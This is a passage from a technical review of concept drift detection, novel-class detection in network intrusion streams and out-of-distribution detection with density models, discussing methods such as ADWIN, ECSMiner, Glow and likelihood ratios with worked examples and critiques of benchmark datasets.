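Blind methods can require a lot of computation. One of Gower-Winter and colleagues' forests retrains every 50 records on all the data so far. On Elec2, this takes about 900 rounds of training, which process some 20 million records, whereas a Hoeffding tree processes each of the 45,312 records once. For their largest stream, with 581,012 records, they retrained only every 5,000 records to save computation. A small device that processes data continuously may lack the computing power even for that, and a detector lets it retrain only when there seems to be a need. On several streams, though, the forest that kept all the old data was the most accurate method, so the case for forgetting old data is weaker where computing power is plentiful.

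Detectors also did better than blind resets on a stream of insect data with six classes and abrupt changes. Naive Bayes scored 53.6% without adaptation, 54.2% with blind resets, 61.2% with DDM and 63.2% with ADWIN. The last-label rule scored only 25.0%, so the stream had no long runs of one label from which frequent restarts could benefit. With Hoeffding trees, blind resets lowered accuracy from 54.9% to 40.0%, since 60 records contain only about ten examples of each class, while ADWIN raised it to 61.3%.

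More alarms do not always improve accuracy either. On a stream of airline flights, one detector raised 36 alarms and its classifier reached an accuracy of 48.64%. Lu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Concept Drift Threshold Determination*, cut the alarms to three and raised accuracy to 58.31% by using a threshold that changes over time. After each alarm, their program runs three models side by side for a while, one suited to a late alarm, one to a timely alarm and one to a false alarm. If the last model, which ignores the alarm, does best, the program raises the threshold. They also proved that even perfect detection, with no delay and no false alarms, may not give the best accuracy. For instance, retraining after a very slight drift can lose more useful knowledge than it gains.

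Since accuracy is an unreliable guide, another approach is to create drifts at known times. Cerqueira, Gomes, Bifet and colleagues (2026) did this with seven real datasets, including Elec2, in *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*. They shuffled the records to remove any existing drift, picked a random moment in the second half of the stream, and altered everything after it in one of four ways: dropping some records of one class, giving one class the label of another, rearranging the columns, or removing all records in which some column was above its median. The change was either sudden or gradual. They repeated each test 50 times with 14 detectors, and counted an alarm as correct only if it came within a set time after the change.

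Sudden changes were generally easier to detect than gradual ones. ADWIN ranked ahead of DDM on all four types of sudden change. On gradual changes, the two were about level on two types and DDM was ahead on the other two. In most tests, both ranked behind STEPD, which compares the error rate in a recent window with the rate before it. Detectors that used only the inputs, and so need no labels, did badly when only the labels changed.

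Shuffling makes the score trustworthy because every drift has a known date. It also removes the runs of labels, so the last-label rule would be right only about half the time on shuffled Elec2 data. The benchmark therefore measures how well detectors find artificial changes in independent records, but it doesn't show how they would cope with real prices. The labels also arrive immediately, as in most such tests. Komorniczak (2026) notes that researchers still have no common framework for evaluating detectors, and compares eight measures of detection quality with classifier performance on synthetic streams in *How well does Classification Accuracy capture Concept Drift Detection Quality?*

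### What happened in May 1997

Elec2 contains one event with a documented cause. The Australian Treasury's *Developments in Electricity* dates the first trade between New South Wales, Victoria and the Australian Capital Territory to May 1997, and the full national market to December 1998, the month in which the record ends. The preparations included the NSW Parliament's *Electricity Legislation Amendment (Wholesale Electricity Market) Bill 1997*, which, according to its explanatory note, was meant to allow the wholesale markets of New South Wales and Victoria to be "harmonised". Once this trade began, demand in Melbourne could affect the price in Sydney through a new mechanism.

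*Are Concept Drift Detectors Reliable Alarming Systems?* dates the drift to 2 May 1997, citing three columns that are constant until then and fluctuate afterwards. According to *Counterfactual Explanations of Concept Drift* (2020), Victoria's price, Victoria's demand and the transfer between the states were new variables, and the older records were filled with constants. The documentation of the drift detection library Frouros prints the first rows of the file, where Victoria's demand is always 0.422915 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the last rows, it changes every half hour.

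Victoria's demand appears constant before May 1997 only because the file has no measurements of it for that period. The dataset repository OpenML lists no missing values in its version of Elec2, but according to R Documentation only 27,552 of the 45,312 records are complete. The other 17,760 make up exactly 370 days. If these are the first 370 days in the file, the real Victorian figures begin around 11 May, more than a week after the market opened.

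*Real World Data Sets are Messy* (2023), a blog post that examines the file closely, reproduces its header, which names a standard tool for replacing missing values with the column's average. Victoria's demand therefore has the same average before and after the real data begin, although it is constant before and varies considerably after. A test that compared only the two averages, as ADWIN does with error rates, would miss this change, which is easily visible on a plot.

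The blog post also found that one whole day appears twice, with identical demand figures. Counting rows from the start of the record puts this day at 4 May 1997, two days after the market opened. The weekday column does not account for the repeat, so from then on it is a day ahead, and Sunday's low demand appears under Monday. For a classifier that uses the day of the week, this copying error causes real drift.

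Within about ten days, the market gained a new mechanism, the file gained three variables, and one day's records were repeated. An alarm from DDM or ADWIN in early May 1997 could have come from any of these changes or from a spell of cold weather. In every case, the response would have been to discard the old classifier and train a new one, although for the repeated day it would have been better to delete the 48 duplicate rows.

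Some methods can identify which columns changed. *Understanding Concept Drift* (2017) recommends measuring drift separately for each column and combination of columns, because a single measure for all of them approaches its maximum as the number of columns grows and stops being informative. *Counterfactual Explanations of Concept Drift* compared the records before and after 2 May 1997 and identified Victoria's demand and the transfer as the important columns. Both columns changed from constants to real measurements, so the method probably detected the start of the recordings rather than an effect of the new market, and a person still had to supply the explanation from outside the file.

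Elec2 also makes the change easier for a program to handle than it was for forecasters at the time. In April 1997, a forecaster whose file covered only New South Wales would have had no column for Victoria's demand. If the forecasts had become worse in May, a new model prompted by DDM would have lacked that column too, like STAGGER without a column for weight. Elec2 includes the Victorian columns from the first record because people assembled the file after they knew about the new market.

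## Finding new kinds of attack in network traffic

The label in Elec2 is always UP or DOWN, whatever happens to the market, but network security has no fixed list of labels because attackers keep inventing new methods. A classifier that has learned normal traffic and 22 kinds of attack gives every connection one of those 23 labels, so it labels the first example of a new attack as an old attack or, worse, as normal traffic.

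Detectors such as DDM and ADWIN respond only to the classifier's known errors, so someone must already have recognised the attack. A one-class detector, like those used to monitor engines and patients, could flag an odd connection at once, but it models only normal traffic, so it can't tell known attacks apart.

Masud, Gao and colleagues (2009), in *Classification and Novel Class Detection in Concept-Drifting Data Streams under Time Constraints*, combined the two lines of research in a program called ECSMiner. It follows drift in the known classes and also looks for new ones, whose arrival they call concept evolution. They knew of no earlier stream classifier that dealt with this. The closest predecessor, OLINDDA, could find new groups of records but allowed only one normal class.

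### How ECSMiner decides that a class is new

ECSMiner cuts the stream into chunks of 2,000 records. Once it has the labels for a chunk, it trains a new classifier, such as a decision tree, on that chunk. It keeps the six classifiers that do best on the latest labelled chunk, and they vote on the label of each new record. It adapts to drift by replacing outdated classifiers.

Each classifier also keeps a summary of its training data. K-means, a standard clustering method, sorts the chunk into 50 groups, and the program stores each group as a sphere with a centre, a radius and a count of its records. A new record that falls inside any sphere of the six classifiers gets a known label immediately, and the rest go into a buffer of outliers. Checking all six prevents many false alarms from drift, because when a known class has moved, the newest classifier's spheres probably cover its new position.

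The program then waits to see whether similar outliers follow. In the main experiments, a record's true label arrived 1,000 records later, and the program had to decide within 400 records. The deadline has to come before the label, since otherwise the program could wait for the label. An earlier version, described in *Integrating Novel Class Detection with Classification for Concept-Drifting Data Streams* (Masud et al., 2009), had neither the label delay nor the deadline.

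For each outlier, the program calculates

score = (b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is the average distance to its q nearest neighbours in the buffer, and b is the average distance to its q nearest neighbours in the closest known class. The score is between −1 and 1, and a positive score means that the record is closer to other outliers than to any known class. The program declares a new class if enough outliers have positive scores according to most of the six classifiers. In the experiments, q was 50, and so was the minimum number of outliers.

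To save time, ECSMiner also clusters the buffer and scores whole clusters. Masud and colleagues estimate that this changes the score of a clear new class by at most about 1/30.

### The closeness test on six connections

Suppose that each connection has two features, the amount of data sent and the number of recent connections to the same computer, both on a scale from 0 to 10. The known examples are three normal connections, at (1, 4), (1, 5) and (2, 4), and three attempts to guess a password, at (9, 2), (9, 3) and (10, 2). Let q be 2. The table shows two possible buffers, each with three outliers.

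| Buffer | Outlier | a | b | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | (5, 8) | 1.00 | 5.00 | 0.80 |
| First | (5, 9) | 1.21 | 5.74 | 0.79 |
| First | (6, 8) | 1.21 | 5.74 | 0.79 |
| Second | (5, 8) | 6.55 | 5.00 | −0.24 |
| Second | (10, 9) | 7.70 | 6.54 | −0.15 |
| Second | (5, 0) | 9.15 | 4.74 | −0.48 |

In the first buffer, all three scores are positive, so ECSMiner declares a new class. In the second, it treats the outliers as unrelated to one another and gives each a known label when the time limit for classifying them expires. The connection at (5, 8) is in both buffers and equally far from the known classes in each, so a novelty score based on that distance would be the same. ECSMiner treats it differently because the other outliers in the two buffers are different.

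### Results on attacks and forests

Masud and colleagues ran their main test on intrusion data from the KDD Cup 1999, a data mining contest. Each record describes one network connection and is labelled as normal or as a particular attack. They used a version with about 490,000 records and 22 kinds of attack, and kept the 34 columns with continuous values. Their second real dataset describes about 581,000 patches of forest, classed into seven types.

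They measured three error rates:

- M_new is the percentage of new-class records that the program mistook for a known class.
- F_new is the percentage of known-class records that it declared new.
- ERR is the percentage of all records that it got wrong in any way, including confusions between known classes.

For comparison, they paired an ordinary ensemble classifier with either a separate OLINDDA model for each class or a single OLINDDA model that absorbed each new class. The table shows the results with decision trees.

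| Data | Method | M_new | F_new | ERR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KDD | ECSMiner | 1.0% | 0.9% | 1.0% |
| KDD | one OLINDDA per class | 13.2% | 4.3% | 5.8% |
| KDD | single OLINDDA | 96.9% | 0.03% | 6.7% |
| Forest | ECSMiner | 0.2% | 3.0% | 4.7% |
| Forest | one OLINDDA per class | 30.7% | 1.1% | 7.9% |
| Forest | single OLINDDA | 70.1% | 0.2% | 8.5% |

The single OLINDDA model missed almost every new attack in the KDD data, yet its total error was only 6.7%, so new classes can't have made up more than about 7% of the records and overall accuracy would have hidden the failure. Masud and colleagues explain that the model added each new class to its definition of normal, which became too broad. OLINDDA also assumes that normal data fill a sphere and that a new class is at least as dense as the normal data. ECSMiner needs neither assumption, because it can cover a class of any shape with many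 small spheres.

ECSMiner's sensitivity came with false alarms on the forest data, where it wrongly labelled 3% of the known records as new. It missed more new-class records when its classifiers used nearest neighbours instead of trees (5.9% on KDD and 8.4% on the forest data).

Masud and colleagues also tested ECSMiner on artificial data with drift but no new classes, and it never declared a new class. This test was easy, though, because the inputs always came from the same range and only the rule for labelling them changed, so the drift didn't move records away from the training data. If the records of a known class suddenly moved to an empty region, they would form a tight group far from the training data, and ECSMiner would probably call them a new class until their labels arrived.

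Masud and colleagues define a class as new if none of the current classifiers has seen it. An attack that disappears for long enough therefore counts as new when it returns, whereas FLORA3 handled such returns by keeping old descriptions.

### Faults in the KDD data

The forest stream is partly artificial because Masud and colleagues reordered it so that each chunk contained two or three classes and new classes appeared at random. The KDD data have more serious faults. *Kddcup 99 dataset*, a documentation page for the machine learning library scikit-learn, states that the traffic came from a closed network into which people injected attacks by hand. It also states that 80.1% of the records are abnormal and describes this share as unrealistic, whereas Masud and colleagues write that most of the records are normal.

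*KDD Cup 1999*, an entry in the dataset catalogue of the German research institute Fraunhofer FKIE, reports that the "time to live" field of the data packets was often enough to identify the attacks in the original traffic. The KDD version fixed some such problems but has many duplicate records, and denial-of-service attacks make up 71% of its test set. These attacks flood a computer with requests that are often nearly identical, so they are about the easiest case for a test that looks for 50 similar outliers. An intruder who needs only five connections to take over a machine would never fill the buffer. Masud and colleagues themselves found that the program misses a new class with fewer than q records in a chunk.

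*Benchmarking datasets for Anomaly-based Network Intrusion Detection* (2018) lists McHugh's earlier objections to the original traffic, including an unrealistic network and a high tolerance for false alarms. In *A Detailed Analysis of the KDD CUP 99 Data Set*, Tavallaee, Bagheri and colleagues concluded that two of the faults lead to a very poor evaluation of anomaly detection, and proposed a cleaned version. Fraunhofer FKIE thinks even this version should be used only with reservations, if at all. In *Exploring discrepancies in findings obtained with the KDD Cup '99 data set*, Engen, Vincent and Phalp note that published findings on the KDD data disagree.

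ECSMiner's advantage over OLINDDA is still informative because both programs were tested on the same flawed records. But the 1.0% of missed attacks is weak evidence of how many would go undetected on a real network.

### Classifiers that leave room for the unknown

Researchers in computer vision came to the same problem from the classifier's side. Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues (2013), in *Toward Open Set Recognition*, formally defined open-set recognition, in which a classifier must be able to reject unknown classes. They measure how open a problem is by counting classes:

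openness = 1 − √(2 × training classes / (testing classes + target classes))

The target classes are those the classifier should recognise. UCI, the university archive that hosts the KDD data, counts 24 kinds of attack in the contest's training data and 14 more that occur only in its test data. If normal traffic counts as a class and the test contains every known class, there are 25 training classes, 39 testing classes and 25 target classes, so the openness is about 12%. Openness would be 0 if the test contained no new classes.

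Ordinary classifiers handle new kinds of events badly because they assign a known class to every input, even one unlike anything in the training data. Suppose that a port sweep, in which an attacker tries one entry point after another, makes between 100 and 200 connections in the training data, while normal users make at most 50. A support vector machine puts the boundary halfway between the two groups, at 75, and labels everything above it a sweep, including a strange event with 900 connections.

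Scheirer and colleagues call this danger open space risk. One way to measure it is

open space risk = (size of the positive region far from known examples) / (size of the whole positive region)

In the port sweep example, let "far" mean more than 25 connections away from any known sweep, and let the scale end at 1,000. The positive region runs from 75 to 1,000, and the part above 225 is far from the known sweeps, so the risk is 775/925, or 84%. A second boundary at 250 would reduce the risk to 25/175, or 14%.

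Their 1-vs-set machine adds such a second boundary. It first trains an ordinary support vector machine with a flat boundary, then places a second plane parallel to that boundary, so that only the slab between the two counts as positive. It then moves both planes to balance open space risk against errors on the training data.

In one experiment, each classifier learned to recognise a class of pictures from 70 examples and 14 pictures from each of five other classes. It then had to find 30 new examples among 435 pictures from 87 other classes. On the 25 classes where the 1-vs-set machine did best, it always beat the ordinary support vector machine, and statistical tests over all classes also mostly favoured it. Every classifier got worse as the share of classes missing from training grew.

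The slab is thin but extends endlessly parallel to the planes, so an unfamiliar picture can still fall inside it, far from any example. According to UCCS's *Open Vision*, the Colorado group's project page, in later versions the probability of belonging to a class decreases with distance from the known data.

Open-set recognition only rejects records that fit no known class. Zhou distinguishes it from learning with emerging new classes, where a user names the new class and the program learns to recognise it while still recognising the old ones. ECSMiner can learn new classes this way, since the labels that arrive after 1,000 records include the new attack's name, and the next classifier trains on them.

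### Streams whose columns come and go

New features are harder to accommodate than new classes. In *Classification and adaptive novel class detection of feature-evolving data streams*, Masud, Chen and colleagues added changing features to the problems a stream classifier should handle. For example, new words keep appearing in a stream of text.

For sensors that fail and others that replace them, Zhou describes what a program can carry over. If some old sensors survive, it can prepare by training two models while all of them still work, one on all the readings x and one on only the readings xₛ from the sensors likely to last. Apart from a penalty on large weights, it minimises

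Σ (w·x − y)² + Σ (wₛ·xₛ − y)² + α Σ (w·x − wₛ·xₛ)²

Here w and wₛ are the weights of the two models, and y is the value to predict. The first two terms make each model fit the data. The third pulls the smaller model towards the predictions of the larger one, and α sets its importance. When the other sensors fail, the smaller model retains some of what they contributed. A third model learns from the surviving and new sensors together, and the program combines the predictions.

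If all the sensors are replaced but the new ones start shortly before the old ones stop, the program can use the overlap to learn to estimate the old readings from the new ones, then feed those estimates to the old model. If there are no shared sensors and no overlap, it has to learn from scratch.

*OEBench* (Diao, Yang and colleagues, 2023) examined 55 real data streams and found that 40% of them had missing values in more than 5% of records. In 80% of the streams, its drift detectors signalled a change in more than 10% of the windows. None of the incremental learning algorithms it reviewed was designed for columns that appear or disappear. A program can fill in a lost column with estimates, but it must either ignore a new column or retrain, which risks losing what it had learned.

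These methods would have helped the forecaster in New South Wales in May 1997 once the Victorian figures started to arrive, but the forecaster couldn't have used them to find out that those figures were needed.

### Telling drift from new classes

ECSMiner combined drift detection and new-class detection in 2009, but Shang, Zhang and Lu (2025), in *Novelty-aware concept drift detection for neural networks*, still describe separate research groups whose detectors confuse the two. A new class can trigger a drift detector, and drift can trigger a novelty detector. This confusion wastes effort because drift requires fresh labels and retraining, while a new class requires someone to find out what it is.

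The method gives each record a distance that tends to be high for new classes, removes a fixed percentage of the records with the highest distances, and compares the rest with the old data. If the rest look unchanged, the method classifies the change as a new class, and otherwise as drift. But if it removes the top 10% and a new class makes up 30% of the records, at least two thirds of the new class remain and would probably look like drift.

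*Open World Autoencoding Drift Detection with Novel Class Recognition* (Komorniczak, 2026) describes OWADD, a program that uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and rebuilds it. OWADD trains the network on the first 200 records without labels, then copies it so that each version can do one job.

The first version looks for drift. The program compares its errors in rebuilding the current chunk of 200 records with up to 1,000 stored errors from earlier chunks. It draws 30 errors from each set and tests whether the recent ones are significantly larger, and it does this 15 times. If the recent errors are significantly larger in more than 30% of the tests, the program signals drift, retrains this version on the current chunk and empties the store.

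The second version looks for new classes. The program estimates how common each size of error was in the first chunk, and marks a record as unknown if its error size was rare in that chunk. It retrains this version only after someone confirms a new class, not after a drift alarm. OWADD needs little memory because it stores one number per record instead of all the features.

Komorniczak tested OWADD on 1,950 artificial streams with 50 features. In the test of new-class recognition, it had the best average rank on balanced accuracy, which is the mean of the success rates on known and unknown records. Its lead over ECSMiner was not statistically significant. When the classes were far apart and five new ones appeared, OWADD accepted 84% of the known records and caught 92% of the new-class records. When the classes were close together, it caught only 42% of the new-class records. ECSMiner was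 at a disadvantage because it received labels only for the first chunk and never updated its classifiers, which are central to how it works.

The design uses one version to detect drift and another to recognize new classes, but the experiments don't show that it can distinguish new classes from drift in known ones. None of the 150 streams in the new-class test had drift in the known classes. If those classes had drifted, the unchanged second version would probably have rebuilt their records badly too, and the program would have marked them as unknown. In the drift test, new classes counted as a form of drift, so the first version was supposed to raise an alarm both for them and for drift in known classes. Komorniczak also used only sudden drifts.

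OWADD evaluates each record separately, so it can't distinguish a single corrupted record from the first member of a new class. ECSMiner is designed to make this distinction using a buffer.

### How much structure can change

ECSMiner can accommodate a new class, a structural change that none of the drift detectors on Elec2 could handle. But the 34 columns and the definition of a class stay fixed. A new class must be a group of records that lie close together and far from the known records, in a space that someone defined beforehand.

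Some new attacks don't fit this description. If an intruder logs in with a stolen password and copies a few files, the connection may look just like one from the account's owner. It then falls inside a known sphere and never reaches the buffer. Zhou points out that a program can't always tell a new class from odd members of known ones. In a harder case, the training data already contained examples of the new class under a known label, possibly because the features were insufficient to distinguish them. He knew of only one study of this case, and it was very preliminary. The closeness test also can't represent a relation between connections, as when twenty computers each probe one entry point, or a change in the rules of a system, which may leave every record where it was.

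The closeness test can also count a variant of a known attack as a new class. UCI notes that some experts consider most novel attacks to be variants of known ones. If an attacker changes one setting of an old tool, the records may move together to an empty region and pass the test. A security team might prefer to extend the old class, because the same defence still works. The distances are the same whether the team extends the old class or creates a new one, so an analyst has to find out what the attack does to decide between them.

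## Image models that took unfamiliar pictures for normal ones

ECSMiner measures distances over 34 columns that people chose to describe a network connection. A photograph has only pixels, and even a small colour one of 32 by 32 pixels, with three brightness values per pixel, is a list of 3,072 numbers. Bishop's 1994 check flags an input as unreliable if it falls where the training data have low density. The check was long impractical for pictures because nobody could estimate density well over so many numbers. By 2018 neural networks could do this, and researchers expected the check to work for pictures too.

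### House numbers that looked more normal than frogs

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* with two standard sets of small photographs. CIFAR-10 shows animals and vehicles, and SVHN shows house numbers. The researchers trained models on CIFAR-10 and expected them to assign low densities to house numbers.

They used deep generative models, which are neural networks that learn the distribution of their training data and can produce new examples from it. Their main model, Glow, is a flow. It turns a picture x into a list z of the same length by a reversible function f, and training adjusts f until z roughly follows a bell curve in every position. The density of a picture is then

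log p(x) = log p(z) + log |∂f/∂x|, where z = f(x)

The last term, the volume term, corrects for how much f stretches or squeezes the space around x. Researchers usually report the result in bits per dimension, which is −log₂ p(x) divided by the number of values in the picture, so a lower figure means a higher density.

| Glow trained on | New pictures of the same kind | Unfamiliar pictures |
|---|---|---|
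| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 3.464 | 2.389 (SVHN, house numbers) |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 2.958 | 1.833 (MNIST, handwritten digits) |

In both cases, the models assigned higher density to the unfamiliar pictures. A gap of 1.075 bits per dimension over 3,072 dimensions comes to about 3,300 bits, so a typical house number had about 2^3300 times the density of a typical CIFAR-10 photograph. A density threshold low enough to accept the CIFAR-10 photographs would also accept nearly all the house numbers.

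AUROC, a common measure for such detectors, is the probability that a random unfamiliar item gets a higher novelty score than a random familiar one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019) measured an AUROC of 0.083 for Glow on this pair (*Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*), so the familiar picture got the higher novelty score about 92% of the time.

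Nalisnick and colleagues ruled out several easy explanations. The whole distribution of house numbers was shifted towards higher density, so a few odd pictures had not distorted the averages. The problem also appeared in PixelCNN, which predicts each pixel from the ones before it, and in the variational autoencoder, a probabilistic kind of autoencoder. House numbers had the higher density throughout training, so stopping earlier would not have helped. Averaging five separately trained Glow models changed almost nothing. The volume term seemed responsible at first, but when they built a version of Glow in which it is the same for every picture, house numbers still had the higher density. When Glow was trained on house numbers instead, it did not give CIFAR-10 pictures a higher density.

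This result concerns the models of 2018, and it never applied to every detector. Serrà and colleagues cite a method from the same year, by Lee and colleagues, that measures distances between a trained classifier's internal features instead of modelling pixels. Its AUROC on the same pair was 0.991.

### Why plain pictures have a high density

Suppose a heart monitor's sensor freezes at 80 beats per minute, and the patient's normal readings follow a bell curve around 80. Every frozen reading then has the highest possible density, so a density threshold never raises an alarm. Data that vary around the same centre as the training data, but vary less, look more normal than the training data.

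Nalisnick and colleagues found the same pattern in the pictures. With a second-order approximation, and assuming that both sets have the same average picture, they derived

difference in average log density ≈ ½ × curvature × (variance of unfamiliar data − variance of training data)

The curvature of log p is negative for a bell curve, so unfamiliar data with a smaller variance than the training data get a higher density. Summed over all pixels, the variances in the three colour channels are 49.6, 52.7 and 53.6 for the house numbers and 61.9, 59.2 and 68.1 for CIFAR-10. Moving the pixels of either set closer to mid-grey raised its density, as the formula predicts. The derivation is rough and covers only the version of Glow with a constant volume term.

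Serrà and colleagues offered the broader explanation that simple pictures get a high density whatever they show. They ran a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 on a dozen sets of pictures. Pictures of a single colour got the highest density and random noise the lowest. When they averaged the noise over larger and larger blocks of pixels, which changes only its complexity, the density rose at each step. The size of a picture's compressed file, a standard stand-in for complexity, correlated with the log density at below −0.9. On house numbers, file size alone gave an AUROC of 0.077, almost the same as the neural network's 0.083.

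*Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* (2020) attributes this to flows learning mostly how neighbouring pixels relate rather than what a picture shows. A smooth wall behind a house number is easy to predict pixel by pixel, even for a model trained only on pictures of frogs and trucks. Diffusion models, a newer type that generates pictures by removing noise step by step, have the same weakness. *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) reports that a picture's complexity strongly affects the likelihood they assign to it.

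### Repairs that compare two models

If easy backgrounds inflate the density, a second model that captures only the background can cancel them out. Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, train one model on the normal data and a second on copies in which they have replaced some of the values at random, typically 10% to 20%. The damage destroys the meaningful patterns but keeps general statistics such as the share of black pixels. The score is

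LLR(x) = log p(x) − log p₀(x)

where p₀ is the background model, and a low value suggests an unfamiliar input.

In an invented example, a picture of a shoe and a picture of a digit each have 784 pixels. The shoe has 400 black background pixels, which contribute −0.01 each to log p, and 384 shoe pixels, which contribute −3 each. The digit has 630 background pixels at −0.01 and 154 stroke pixels at −5. The totals are −1,156 for the shoe and −776 for the digit, so the digit has the higher density even though the model predicts its strokes badly. If the background model gives −0.01 for black pixels, −4 for shoe pixels and −5 for strokes, the log-likelihood ratio is 384 for the shoe and 0 for the digit. Ren and colleagues found this pattern in real pictures, with ratios near zero for digits and mostly positive for clothing.

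Serrà and colleagues use an ordinary file compressor as the second model:

S(x) = −log₂ p(x) / d − L(x)

where d is the number of values and L(x) is the compressed size in bits per value. A high S suggests an unfamiliar input. Their PixelCNN++ model needed an average of 2.21 bits for a CIFAR-10 picture and 1.19 for a house number. If the compressor needed, say, 3.0 and 1.5 bits, S would be −0.79 for the CIFAR-10 picture and −0.31 for the house number, which puts them in the right order.

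The table shows the AUROC before and after each correction.

| Familiar data | Unfamiliar data | Density alone | Ren and colleagues | Serrà and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | Handwritten digits | 0.089 | 0.994 | 0.967 |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.095 | 0.931 | 0.929 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.526 | not tested | 0.535 |
| Known bacteria | Later discoveries | 0.626 | 0.755 | not tested |

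The corrections work well when the unfamiliar images are visibly plainer. But with this model, the correction barely helped on CIFAR-100, which contains other everyday objects in the same style.

The last row is the most realistic test. Ren and colleagues trained on DNA fragments, each 250 letters long, from ten classes of bacteria known before 2011, and tested on 60 classes discovered after 2016. The density the model assigned to a fragment depended heavily on its share of the letters G and C, much as the density of an image depended on its black pixels. Correcting for this helped, but with an AUROC of 0.755, the score still wrongly ranks about one in four pairs of a known and a new fragment.

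Both methods also depend on a choice of second model. Ren and colleagues tuned theirs on other unfamiliar data, such as bacteria discovered between 2011 and 2016. Serrà and colleagues write that the choice of compressor made little difference except in a few isolated cases. In one of them, a Glow model trained on clothing had an AUROC of 0.997 for handwritten digits with the compressor FLIF. With JPEG2000 the AUROC was 0.493, no better than guessing.

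### Typical sets

A different repair starts from the fact that the densest point of a distribution may almost never occur. In the heart monitor example, there are 1,440 independent readings a day, with a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of 10. On nearly every day, the average squared distance of the readings from 80 is between 89 and 111. A day on which every reading is exactly 80 has the highest density, but its average squared distance is 0 and it practically never happens. Statisticians call the days that do happen the typical set. In general, a list of d independent readings from a bell curve with standard deviation σ lies at a distance of about σ√d from the list in which every reading equals the mean.

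In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) turned this into a test that flags densities that are too high as well as too low. It takes a batch of M inputs and flags it if

| average of −log p over the batch − average of −log p over the training data | > ε

The test's threshold, ε, was set by drawing many batches from held-out normal data. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of pairs of house-number images and every batch of ten, with false alarms on about 1% of normal batches. Because the test needs batches, it is more like a drift detector than a novelty detector, and it assumes that all the images in a batch come from one source.

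The test fails when the model assigns similar densities to familiar and unfamiliar pictures. With a PixelCNN trained on clothing, it flagged only 1% of batches of letters in unusual typefaces, even with 25 pictures per batch. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, it flagged only about 20% of CIFAR-100 batches of 150 pictures. *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (2024) describes the house numbers as lying in a region with high density but so little volume that the model almost never generates pictures there. This also explains why the effect goes only one way, since simpler data lie in such low-volume regions.

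### The same data in other coordinates

All of these explanations treat the high density a model assigns to a picture of a house number as a defect in the model. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue that even a perfect model would have this problem, because a density depends on how someone chose to write the data down. Schölkopf and colleagues made the same point about densities in 2000.

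Let X be uniform on the interval from 0 to 1. Its density is 1 everywhere, so no value is less dense than another. Now store Y = X² instead. Anyone can recover X by taking the square root, so Y carries exactly the same information. Its density follows from the probability that Y is at most y:

P(Y ≤ y) = P(X ≤ √y) = √y

p(y) = 1 / (2√y)

At y = 0.01 the density is 5, at y = 0.81 it is 0.56, and at y = 1 it reaches its minimum of 0.5. A detector that flags the least dense 5% therefore flags every X above 0.95. If the file stores (1 − X)² instead, the same detector flags every X below 0.05, even though the underlying data are the same.

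The reason is that squaring stretches one end of the scale and squeezes the other. The values of X from 0.9 to 1 hold 10% of the probability, and squaring spreads them over the interval from 0.81 to 1. The values from 0 to 0.1 also hold 10%, and squaring packs them between 0 and 0.01. For any smooth reversible function f of one variable, the rule is

density of f(x) = density of x / |f′(x)|

For lists of numbers, the volume term in Glow's formula plays the role of f′.

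Le Lan and Dinh use the rule to show that a change of coordinates can rank points by density in any order, including the reverse of the original. For any positive score s(x) that stays above some minimum, they choose f so that f′(x) = p(x)/s(x). The new density is then p(x) divided by p(x)/s(x), which is s(x). In two or more dimensions, a reversible change of coordinates can even swap the densities of a normal point and an abnormal one while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. The typicality test also fails, because after a suitable change every point has the same density and is therefore typical.

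They also give the example of a picture in which most pixels are near black, spread evenly over about 1,000 shades. About one pixel in a thousand is white, and one in ten thousand is a particular dark grey. A perfect density model flags only the dark grey pixels, because white is as common as any single near-black shade. People would pick out the white pixels and overlook the dark grey ones, because they see the near-black shades as one group, which the density does not reflect.

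Data does get stored in such awkward coordinates. Image files commonly store something close to the square root of the light intensity, so squaring the stored values roughly recovers the intensity. Le Lan and Dinh also mention sensors tuned for particular purposes and arbitrary shrinking of pictures, transformations that nobody chose with anomaly detection in mind.

A stronger objection is that the distributions of CIFAR-10 pictures and house numbers may not overlap. If a house number had zero probability under the true distribution of CIFAR-10, its density would be zero in any coordinates, and only an error in the model could explain a high value. Another paper from around the same time draws this conclusion. Le Lan and Dinh reply that even the slightest random noise in the pictures makes the two distributions overlap. Their theorems show that a better density model would give no guarantee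 against such failures, but not that coordinates caused the failure with the house numbers.

Likelihood ratios avoid part of the problem, because a change of coordinates divides p(x) and p₀(x) by the same factor and leaves their ratio unchanged. But someone has to choose p₀, which amounts to guessing what anomalies look like. Bishop's original score also depends on such a guess, since it equals a ratio with a uniform p₀. Whether data are uniform depends on the coordinates, since data that are uniform in X are not uniform in X².

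Even with fixed coordinates, the true density may not give the best ranking. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, take normal data from a bell curve around 0 and unfamiliar data from one around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The correct model of the normal data, centred on 0, gives an AUROC of about 0.86. A wrong model centred far below both gives 0.92, because it ranks larger values as more novel and the unfamiliar values tend to be larger.

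### Detection with pretrained features in 2025 and 2026

Much current work scores the internal features of large networks that other people have already trained, rather than the pixels. DINOv3, for example, learned from about 1.7 billion pictures without labels. Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, pass each picture through such a network without changing it and compute

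score(z) = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

where z is the picture's list of features, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the features of normal pictures. This is the squared Mahalanobis distance. It extends the division by the standard deviation that separated a fever from a fast pulse, and it also takes account of features that vary together.

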